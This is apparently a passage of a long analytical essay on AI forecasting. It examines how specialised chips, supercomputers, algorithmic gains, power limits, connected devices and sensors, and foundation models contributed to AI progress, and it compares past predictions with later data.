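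Politics could also delay general AI. Lifland and colleagues forecast 2027 on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development down by much, and thezvi points out that the dates move later if companies or governments limit the pace or pause. The AI Impacts question about tasks is similarly conditional on science continuing without major disruption. Readers who think a slowdown is likely would have to adjust these dates themselves, much as with the panel's 80%. For example, someone who sees a 55% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, would put the overall chance at about 39%.

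## How much did specialised chips and supercomputers contribute?

In the mid-2010s, chipmakers were struggling to keep Moore's law going, yet the largest supercomputers seemed to have overtaken the human brain. Scott and colleagues discuss both developments in their 2017 paper and report that Intel expected transistor counts to keep doubling for perhaps five more years. They also write that the number of transistors per chip had been levelling off since the early 2000s, but their chart shows processing speeds, not transistor counts. A chip can gain transistors without running any faster, and the extra transistors turned out to be very useful for AI.

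They list estimates of 10^16 (Kurzweil's), 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations per second for the brain. They put the computing capacity of the whole world in 2015 at between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21. That exceeds only the two lower estimates, although they conclude that the world's capacity had surpassed the brain's. If the highest estimate is right, the world needed thousands of times more computing power to match one person's brain.

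### Why wasn't brain-level speed enough?

Computers that match Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed are now common, but that speed alone does not produce general AI. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, so ten of them match his estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single installation, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips of this kind in March 2025.

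The simplest reason is that a speed isn't an amount of work. An estimate of the brain's speed might indicate how fast a computer must be to run a human-like mind that somebody has already built. Building one by training takes a total number of operations, which is speed multiplied by time. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. A computer running at 10^16 operations per second would need about 4,000 years for that, if 40% of its theoretical speed went into useful work, as Pilz and colleagues assume. Summit, the American government machine that led the field in 2019, was about 350 times faster and would still have needed 11 years. (Pilz and colleagues print Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19, but their statement that Colossus was over 50 times faster only works with 3.5 × 10^18.)

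Fast computers also need suitable programs. Summit's designers built it for many kinds of scientific work, which did not yet include training enormous language models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so researchers in 2015 would have lacked it even if their computers had been a thousand times faster.

### How did chips keep improving?

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Each entry in the result is a sum of products that doesn't depend on the other entries, so a chip can calculate thousands of them at once. An AI accelerator can fit more multipliers than an ordinary processor because it doesn't need as much circuitry to handle programs that branch unpredictably.

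Designers have since taken the same idea further with tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix in one step. They have also shortened the numbers that chips work with. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers between 2019 and 2025. A number half as long takes half the memory and a much smaller multiplier, so a chip can handle more of them. Neural networks tolerate the resulting rounding errors, which could ruin a physics simulation.

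These changes explain why accelerators improved faster than their basic circuits did. Raw operations per second rose by about 20% a year, according to Epoch AI, and tensor cores and shorter number formats added further gains. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman finds that performance at 16-bit precision grew by 36% a year, and credits rising transistor counts and better manufacturing as well as specialised design.

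Memory improved more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from memory grew about 19% a year, doubling every four years. An H100 can fetch about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers per second but perform about 1,000 trillion operations on them. To run at full speed, it has to use each number about 600 times. This is possible in training, where the same weights apply to many examples at once, but harder when a chatbot produces one word at a time for one user. Links between chips can cause similar delays. A large model has to be spread over many chips, and an H100 exchanges data with its neighbours just over a quarter as fast as it reads its own memory.

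Performance per dollar matters more to a forecast than the speed of any one chip. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The longer-term rate is similar. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its 2016 predecessor, the P100, but has about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose by roughly 49% a year.

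That is close to the historical rate. Scott and colleagues cite a 2008 study which found that computing per dollar had grown by 33% to 51% a year since 1940, depending on the measure. Specialised chips seem to have kept that trend going after ordinary processors fell behind, without speeding it up. Kurzweil was right that something would take over from Moore's law, but he expected growth to accelerate, and his curve gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second per 1,000 dollars in 2025. At Epoch AI's average for the end of that year, 1,000 dollars of AI chips provided about 9 × 10^13 at 16-bit precision. Kurzweil's figure is several hundred times higher, and correcting for inflation would only roughly halve that ratio. The speed he expected to cost 1,000 dollars by about 2023 still cost more than 200,000 dollars in 2025.

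Some chips are far better than the average. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, though this is partly because the comparison uses Google's cost of obtaining its own chips but the price Nvidia charges customers. Google's chips are also now produced in large numbers. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. All these comparisons use theoretical peak speeds, which can overstate progress but can also understate it. Over one year, for example, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

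Popular roadmaps also include more exotic hardware. Scott and colleagues list neuromorphic computing, which imitates biological neural networks to make hardware more efficient, and Hyzy includes quantum computing among his four converging technologies. Neither has made a visible contribution to the leading models. All 24 accelerators in Epoch AI's price analysis are conventional digital chips, as are the several others it lists as excluded.

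### Science machines and AI clusters

Builders of scientific supercomputers aimed for exascale, or 10^18 operations per second. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first officially ranked machine to reach it, about four years later than American planners had originally hoped. The ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, which many simulations need. In the 16-bit arithmetic that suits AI, an earlier supercomputer, Summit, had passed 10^18 operations per second by 2019.

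AI supercomputers then improved faster than scientific ones had. Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that the performance of the ten fastest grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. The performance of the fastest scientific machine grew 1.45-fold a year from 1994 to 2023. Over six years, growth of 2.5-fold a year produces a 240-fold gain, while 1.45-fold a year produces a ninefold one. Better chips and more chips each contributed about 1.6-fold a year to the growth in AI supercomputer performance. Power use doubled annually, and hardware costs nearly doubled.

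The speed of the leading machine grew more slowly than 2.5-fold a year. Colossus in 2025 was about 57 times as fast as Summit in 2019, which is growth of 1.9-fold a year. Summit and several other machines from 2017 and 2018 were far above the trend line, and Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether these machines were really exceptional or whether they missed comparable systems. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

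The change in ownership is clearer. Companies' share of the computing power in the data rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the most expensive AI supercomputer in June 2022 was still Frontier, with a reported cost of $200 million. Three years later it was Colossus, with over $7 billion of hardware. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for larger machines, which produce better models, which attract customers and more investment. The futurist roadmaps also predicted a cycle, but in this one the machines improve largely because customers and investors pay for more of them.

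By November 2026, the largest AI data centers used about as much electricity as a city such as San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. The order is uncertain because Epoch AI expects a fifth of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Colossus 2 ranks first in computing power, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

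Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. The computing record has therefore risen by about 40% a year relative to the electrical record. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, by Rahman, finds the same yearly gain in energy efficiency for leading chips.

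### What made training runs grow?

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of recent chips has risen 1.49-fold a year, which together give 5.2-fold growth. On a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to divide credit between factors that multiply, cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the growth and larger budgets for the rest.

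Epoch AI also breaks the growth down into physical factors, using leading models since 2018. The table multiplies together Epoch AI's estimates of how much each factor grows in one year. It also includes better algorithms, at the threefold yearly rate from Epoch AI's later data. This is the same rate that revealed the error in Cotra's forecast.

| Source of growth | Factor in one year | Running product |
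|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| More chips | 1.69 | 2.4 |
| Longer training | 1.53 | 3.6 |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 11 |

The table has no row for larger budgets because they pay for the extra chips and longer runs, so including them would count the same growth twice. The product of the physical factors, 3.6, is somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly over the same period, because many models lack data on some factors. The final figure is close to the 10.7-fold growth in effective compute that Alexander reports.

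Faster chips account for only about a seventh of the total growth. Without them, effective compute would have grown nearly eightfold a year instead of elevenfold, and a gap of eight orders of magnitude would take about nine years to close instead of just under eight. That share somewhat understates their importance, because with 2018 chips developers would have needed far more chips and far more electricity to reach the same total. But better chips alone probably did not bring about the AI of the 2020s, since companies also bought many more of them and used them for longer.

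### How fast do algorithms improve?

The threefold rate is the least certain number in the table. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or increasing it 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Replacing the 3 in the table with these rates gives total growth of 7-fold to 19-fold a year.

Researchers usually express progress as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs one-tenth of the computation to match an old one, the gain is tenfold. Anson Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of language models to estimate a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a common scale of capability and produced higher but broadly consistent estimates.

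Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the gain. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained small language models and removed improvements, such as newer optimisers, one at a time. Most contributed less than a twofold gain. The individual gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowance for methods they didn't test, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. Spread over 11 years, that is at most about 1.5-fold a year.

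Gundlach and colleagues explain the missing progress by arguing that some methods help more as training runs grow. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. At the scale of 2017's training runs, they estimate about a seventy-seventh. The other large change, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data, also helps mainly at large scale. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the progress the researchers can account for by 2023, measured in logarithms.

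The answer therefore depends on the size of the training run and on the old method chosen for comparison. Progress that looks very large when measured against an LSTM looks modest when measured against an early transformer. The newest methods also tend to appear in the largest models, so estimates of their effect based on published models can include gains that came from computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten, which still leaves a doubling every year.

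The small-scale results are not a reliable measure of the true rate, because the largest model tested had 29 million parameters and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate far beyond that. But if the explanation is even partly right, the rows of the table aren't independent. The growing gain from algorithms would then depend on training runs getting larger, so anything that stopped the runs from growing would also slow algorithmic progress. Compute forecasts such as Cotra's, which multiply separate trends, leave this out.

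### What could slow the growth by 2030?

One of the factors, the length of training runs, may stop growing very soon. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, since a developer would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. On the current trend, leading models would reach that limit around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, which would add to the demand for electricity.

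Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint. If their trends continued, the leading machine of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. They thought the chips and the money could probably be found. So far, construction has kept up with their projection. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts for computing in 2028. With cooling and other losses, that is around 2.7 gigawatts, almost exactly what doubling Colossus's 300 megawatts every year from March 2025 would give. Sites of this size take about two years to build, so much of what will operate in mid-2028 is already under construction. It will be harder to reach nine gigawatts by 2030, which means more than tripling the record again in two years.

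Companies are trying to work around the limits of the grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data-centre projects of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021, and the largest would have their own off-grid power supplies. Developers could also split a training run between several sites. Neither approach requires a technical breakthrough, though announced projects may still be far from having a working power supply.

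A shortage of memory chips would limit the number of accelerators however much electricity was available, because every accelerator needs its own fast memory. Any such limit should show up in sales. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

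Money seems likely to be less of a constraint over the next year or two than at the end of the decade. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow between July and September, forcing them to draw on savings or raise money elsewhere. A later case study of Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

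Investment in AI data centres and equipment was already 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49% more of it each year, spending must grow by about 68% a year. Allowing for some economic growth, it would reach around a tenth of GDP by early 2030. That seems very unlikely unless AI is earning enormous sums by then. Leading developers' computing power could still grow faster than the world total for a while, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

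To estimate roughly how much the limits matter, suppose that training runs stop getting longer, that the largest run uses a fixed share of the largest site, and that energy efficiency improves by 34% a year, as Pilz and colleagues found for whole machines.

| Case | Yearly growth in training compute | Growth from 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Current trend continues | 5-fold | 625-fold |
| Power at the largest site doubles every year | 2.7-fold | about 50-fold |
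| Power at the largest site grows by half every year | 2-fold | about 16-fold |

In the slower cases, training runs in 2030 would be 12 to 40 times smaller than if the trend continued. Developers could make up some of the difference, because from 2019 to 2025 the largest company machines were consistently about ten times as powerful as the largest training runs required. A company that devoted its whole machine to one run could recover most of the loss in the middle case, but it could do this only once and would have no chips left on that machine for experiments or customers.

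Even the slowest case closes a gap of eight orders of magnitude in about ten years if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If algorithmic progress also slows to 1.5-fold a year, closing the gap takes about 17 years, which puts the date back in the 2040s.

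## How much did connected devices and sensors contribute?

Chips and supercomputers clearly contributed, because training runs on them, but connected devices and sensors can contribute to training only through their data. The roadmaps forecast huge amounts of data from tens of billions of devices and trillions of sensors.

### Fifty billion devices by 2020

In February 2010 Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010). Six weeks later, Fortune's *Ericsson CEO* (2010) quoted him calling this a "vision", in which pacemakers, cash registers and electricity meters would send computers a steady stream of information.

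Dave Evans, the chief futurist of Cisco's consulting arm, made the same prediction a year later, but the method he describes doesn't produce that number. *The Internet of Things* (Evans, 2011) starts from 500 million devices in 2003 and a finding by researchers in China that the internet doubles in size every 5.32 years. That gives about 1.25 billion devices in 2010 and 4.6 billion in 2020. Evans instead gives 12.5 billion for 2010 and doubles it every five years to reach 50 billion in 2020. He attributes the high 2010 figure to smartphones and tablets, but that is more than six devices for every internet user. The figure is also almost exactly ten times what his method gives, which may be due to a misplaced decimal point or may be a coincidence.

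Both predictions included phones. Ericsson's covered everything from phones to tractors, with about 20 billion IoT devices on mobile networks, according to Hunn's *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*. IEEE Spectrum's *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016) reports that by 2016 Evans had lowered his forecast to 30 billion and Ericsson expected 28 billion by 2021. It also includes forecasts from several market research firms. Cisco also published a lower forecast in *Sizes, Shapes and Screens, Oh My*.

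IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) gives a total of 21.7 billion connected devices at the end of 2020. Ten billion were phones, laptops and other computers, and the other 11.7 billion were IoT devices such as connected cars, smart-home products and industrial equipment. The table compares each forecast with the matching count.

| Forecast for 2020 | Phones and computers included? | Forecast (billions) | Count (billions) |
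|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson in 2010, Evans in 2011 | Yes | 50 | 21.7 |
| IHS Markit in 2016 | Yes | 30.7 | 21.7 |
| Cisco, later forecast | Yes | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| IDC in 2016 | No | 28.1 | 11.7 |
| Gartner in 2016 | No | 20.8 | 11.7 |

Even forecasts made only four years ahead were too high, and IDC's was 2.4 times the actual figure. The largest error was for mobile networks, which were forecast to have 20 billion IoT connections in 2020. Zawya's *Global cellular IoT connections grew 12%* gives 1.74 billion for that year.

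The counts are rough too. ABI Research's *By 2026, Cellular IoT Devices Will Hit a Global Total* (2020) gives a figure of 6.6 billion IoT devices for 2020, little more than half of IoT Analytics' number. Firms usually add up sales and subtract an allowance for discarded devices, but they often can't tell how many buyers ever connect the product. An analyst at IHS Markit told IEEE Spectrum that perhaps only half of cars and accessories are ever connected.

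Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) and IoT Analytics' *State of enterprise IoT* (2026) both put the number of IoT devices at about 21 billion at the end of 2025, excluding phones and computers. The match may be partly luck, because the two firms differ widely on how many of those devices use mobile networks. Transforma Insights counts 2.4 billion, while IoT Analytics counts 22% of its total, or about 4.6 billion, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). These should be among the easiest devices to count, since mobile operators keep records of their connections.

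If the number of phones and computers stays near ten billion, the total number of connected devices will pass 50 billion around 2030 based on IoT Analytics' forecast, or around 2033 based on Transforma Insights'. These dates are uncertain. In 2018 IoT Analytics forecast 21.5 billion IoT devices for 2025, which was almost exactly right, but two years later it raised the forecast to 30.9 billion, which was far too high.

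### Trillions of sensors

One device can hold many sensors, and some forecasters expected sensors to become cheap enough to put in food packaging and walls. In 2010 Hewlett-Packard proposed a "Central Nervous System of the Earth" with one to ten trillion sensors, according to *Here there be dragons, a pre-roadmap construct for IoT service infrastructure*, an academic study of what such a system would need. In 2012 the sensor entrepreneur Janusz Bryzek started an initiative called TSensors to bring it about. In his talk *TSensors and Exponential Abundance*, Whalley (2017), an adviser to the initiative, mentions a General Electric plan for ten trillion printed pollution sensors by 2025. He also cites a Hitachi study which estimated that disaster and infrastructure monitoring alone would need 1.4 trillion sensors by the same year.

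These forecasts differ in what they count. *Towards the trillion sensors market* discusses whether manufacturers could sell a trillion sensors a year within a decade. According to eeNews Europe's *Trillion sensor summit looks at the future of the IoT*, Bryzek predicted that double-digit trillions of sensors would be in operation within 15 years.

Sensor sales have stayed in the tens of billions of units a year. Yole Group's *Status of the MEMS Industry 2026* (2026) reports shipments of 33 billion MEMS devices in 2025. MEMS are tiny mechanical parts on a chip, such as the motion sensors and microphones in phones. This count includes some parts that aren't sensors, such as printer heads, and excludes ordinary camera chips. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) uses a narrower definition and gives a figure of 22 billion IoT sensors for the same year.

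Sensor shipments at first seemed to be keeping pace with the roadmap that Bryzek had laid out in 2014. Manufacturers shipped about 40 billion sensors of all kinds in the 2017 fiscal year, which 樋崎 and 大塚 considered close to that path in *IoTエッジデバイスを支えるセンサー業界の今後*, a Japanese consultancy report. But to reach a trillion a year by 2025, sales would have had to grow by half every year.

The cost of building sensors into working systems seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the price of the sensors themselves. TSensors considered a price of one dollar per sensor a precondition for a trillion-sensor world, and the average MEMS device cost about 52 cents in 2025, based on Yole Group's figures. But TSensors also conservatively estimated that building each sensor into a working system would cost another 15 dollars. At 16 dollars each, a trillion sensors would cost 16 trillion dollars, about 43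 times the world's IoT revenue in 2025, which Transforma Insights puts at 368 billion dollars for hardware, connections and services.

Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020), part of a research agenda from the American chip industry, contains the best-known forecast of sensor data. It forecasts about 45 trillion sensors in 2032, producing more than a million zettabytes (10^27 bytes) a year. If every microelectromechanical (MEMS) device were a sensor and lasted ten years, ten years of sales at the 2025 rate would put about a third of a trillion in use. That number would have to double every year to reach 45 trillion by 2032.

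Both numbers also appear in Whalley's talk three years earlier, where 45 trillion is the number of devices needed to provide everyone with food, healthcare, clean energy and a clean environment. The forecast of 45 trillion devices may therefore have started as an estimate of how many were needed.

The data forecast implies about 22 terabytes per sensor per year, or 0.7 megabytes per second, which is plausible for a video camera but not for a sensor in a milk carton. Evans describes a Dutch company that puts sensors in cows' ears and collects about 200 megabytes a year from each cow. The plan's average sensor would produce about 110,000 times as much.

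### What did the models learn from?

In 2020 there were less than half as many connected devices as Evans had predicted, yet AI went on to improve faster than most experts expected. Evans also expected a "direct correlation" between the data people collect and the wisdom they gain. If the same were true of AI, the shortfall in devices and sensors should have slowed its progress.

The training mixtures published for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3 explain why the shortage did so little harm, since neither has a category for device readings. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 60% of GPT-3's training text came from a filtered copy of much of the public web, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a mixture of about 15 trillion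 tokens, half of it general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Meta then refined the model with AI-generated examples and human judgements of its answers.

Companies have disclosed less about their newest models, so outsiders can't rule out some use of sensor data, such as meter readings. But such data seems unlikely to explain much of the improvement in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate problems and check the answers automatically.

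Phones and cameras are the important exception. Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet to teach a model to connect pictures with words (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). By then, people took most of their photographs with phones. Connected devices therefore did contribute if phones are included, as in Evans's count, but they contributed very little under IoT Analytics' definition, which leaves phones out.

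Phone pictures were also useful because people chose the subjects, wrote captions and put the pictures where companies could copy them. A water meter's readings have no captions, and they usually stay with the utility.

### Why did the other data go unused?

Much of the data from connected devices never travels far enough for anyone to train on it. Sensor readings can lose their value within milliseconds, so the Semiconductor Research Corporation wants devices to use them on the spot and pass on only about one part in 100,000. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) blamed machine learning for a rush to "get all the data that you can grab", and warned that capturing, storing and moving it takes a lot of power. Network operators earned an average of only 0.31 euros a month per cellular IoT connection in 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn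 in 2025* (2026). Prices differ between networks, but revenue that low suggests that most of these devices send very little data.

The data that does reach a server is hard to combine. Evans described the IoT of 2011 as a loose collection of "disparate, purpose-built networks" and expected common standards to follow. By 2019, according to IoT Analytics, companies had more than 620 software platforms for managing devices to choose from. One factory may record a pump's vibration every second and another its average over an hour, under different names and in different units. Web pages also vary in format, but a language model can read nearly all of them as text.

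Owners also have reasons to keep the data private. A home's electricity use shows when its residents are away, and a factory's machine records may reveal how it makes its products. *Here there be dragons* lists privacy, security and a shortage of radio spectrum among the "tremendous technical hurdles" to a trillion-sensor system.

Even if every owner agreed to share, most of the data would help little with the tasks that language models have improved at. Transforma Insights classes almost 60% of IoT devices as consumer products, and expects the largest groups by 2035 to be inventory systems (particularly electronic shelf labels) and audiovisual equipment such as televisions and smart speakers. A shelf label displays a price that the shop's computer already stores. Ten years of thermostat readings would barely help a model draft a contract. They could help it predict when a boiler will fail,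 but only if somebody recorded which boilers failed and why.

So far, connected devices have contributed less to AI than AI has to them. Whalley expected sensors to produce more data than programmers could write algorithms for, so that deep learning would be needed to process it. IoT Analytics reports that in 2024 and 2025 suppliers began to use generative AI with industrial data so that staff could ask about their machines in plain language. Hitachi uses AI agents to monitor and maintain 30,000 industrial assets. Fewer than 1% of IoT devices had a dedicated AI chip at the end of 2025, though IoT Analytics expects that share to rise quickly. It also expects AI to increase demand for device data, and therefore the number of connected devices.

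### Has a small child seen more data than a language model?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argues that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. In March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he published a short calculation to support this. A large language model of the time trained on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumes ten bytes per second for each fibre:

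16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10^15 bytes.

The child has therefore taken in about 50 times as much data through its eyes as the model has through text.

But a byte of vision usually carries less information than a byte of text. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in over a gigabyte on LeCun's figures, nearly all of it repetition. The Semiconductor Research Corporation illustrates the brain's compression with 8.75 million bits per second of sensory data, of which only 100 bits per second become conscious. Over 16,000 hours, the larger rate gives about 6 × 10^13 bytes, three times the model's text. The smaller rate gives about 700 megabytes, nearly 30,000 times less than the text. Whether the child or the model takes in more data therefore depends on where one measures between the eye and conscious thought.

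LeCun answers that repetition is useful because a system learns how the world works by predicting one part of a scene from another. This is a good point about learning, but it doesn't justify the figure of 50, because it makes the value of the data depend on what a learner can extract from it. Children born blind also develop general intelligence, so visual data can't be essential to it, at least for people.

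Even if LeCun is right about the importance of continuous, detailed experience of the physical world, the roadmaps focused on the wrong devices. Video comes much closer to that experience than readings from meters and thermostats do, and the internet already holds an enormous amount of video.

### Robots and cars

Meta tested a version of LeCun's idea with a world model, a program that learns to predict how a scene will change. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes, Fan and colleagues trained one on more than a million hours of internet video. They then added 62 hours of recordings from robot arms so that it could predict the effects of a robot's movements. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that had provided none of its training data. A person supplied pictures of the goal, and the model planned movements to reach it. It picked up an unfamiliar object and put it in the right place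 in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were simple ones on a tabletop, and a household robot would need to fail much less often.

In *π0.5* (2025), the American robotics company Physical Intelligence describes a harder test of a robot foundation model, a single model that can control robots in many different tasks. The company sent wheeled robots with two arms to tidy bedrooms and clean kitchens in homes that were not in the training data. The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household work, but about 98% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robots and the web. The robots could often work through a job lasting ten minutes or more, though they still made mistakes. With data from about 100 homes, the model performed nearly as well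 in a new home as a model that had trained in that home. This suggests that varied training data matters a great deal, and that robots can learn much of what they need from data that no robot collected.

Self-driving cars are the best example of what dedicated sensors can do. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and laser scanners, and the company can train its software on what the fleet records. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared its driverless cars with human drivers over that distance in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The distance is large enough to take the result seriously, even though the company was assessing its own product. But the cars drove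 only in areas that Waymo had chosen and prepared for, and the huge amount of sensor data produced a system that drives very well and can't do anything else.

Physical AI is still a small business compared with chatbots. Ericsson had forecast that 50 billion devices would be sending data by 2020. In November 2026, it listed physical AI among the applications that "have yet to scale", according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Ericsson Mobility Report November 2026* (2026). Mobile networks still typically carry about nine bytes to devices for every byte the devices send.

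The number of sensors in the world is almost irrelevant to a forecast that covers only non-physical work, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's. Sensors matter more if general AI has to do every task, because machines will probably need far more experience of physical work than robots have had so far. Hours of varied, recorded physical work would be a better measure of progress towards that than the number of connected devices, which includes things like electronic shelf labels that give robots nothing to learn from.

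## Did general ability come from joining narrow systems?

Forecasters who score vision, language and robotics separately usually assume that each field will mature on its own and that engineers will then combine them. Scott and colleagues call this "conceivably the only way" general AI could emerge, and cite a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in support. Harnad's best-known argument from that year is that a program's symbols have to get their meaning from perception. This supports building language on top of vision, but not waiting for all six of Scott and colleagues' fields to mature.

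Their account of conversation illustrates what joining would involve. They describe a chain of steps in which a machine recognises speech, works out the grammar and meaning, considers the context and produces a spoken reply. If each step has its own program, errors accumulate. If five programs are each right 95% of the time (a made-up figure) and fail independently, the whole chain is right only 77% of the time. Later programs also can't recover information that earlier ones discarded, such as a sarcastic tone missing from the transcript.

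### Is narrow success a first step?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, called this sort of reasoning the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to treating a monkey's climb up a tree as progress towards a moon landing. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, repeated the objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She saw no reason to think that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, although people had described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. She and Dreyfus both thought that narrow systems lacked common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing it.

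If they are right, general AI may still be possible, but scores on narrow tasks are very weak evidence of how far away it is, which would undermine the Pardee Center's model.

Other researchers expected general ability to come from scale. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that methods that make use of more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on specialists' knowledge of a field. On this view, work on separate programs for grammar, vision and planning would mostly be wasted, because one general method with enough computing power would outperform them all.

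### One model, many tasks

Events have favoured Sutton. The leading systems of 2026 are foundation models, each a single large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. Developers did not build them by joining narrow systems such as a Go program, a translator and a face recogniser.

Language models get their basic training from one narrow-sounding task, predicting the next word (or piece of a word) in texts on a very wide range of subjects. A model has to be able to add to predict well what follows "17 + 26 =", and it has to know some French to predict how the English translation of a French sentence ends. The same training procedure therefore improves many skills at once, without anyone having to list them.

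*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, a 2019 paper by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, described GPT-2, a single model that could already do several tasks to some extent. It would summarise an article if the researchers added "TL;DR:" at the end. It could also translate a little French, although they had tried to remove non-English pages from its training data. A year later, the largest version of GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time after seeing some examples, while a version less than a tenth of its size managed it only about half the time.

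Developers then trained models on pictures as well as text. The next big change was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out long attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported that this training alone raised a model's score on an American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model of this type, did so well on a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles that ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

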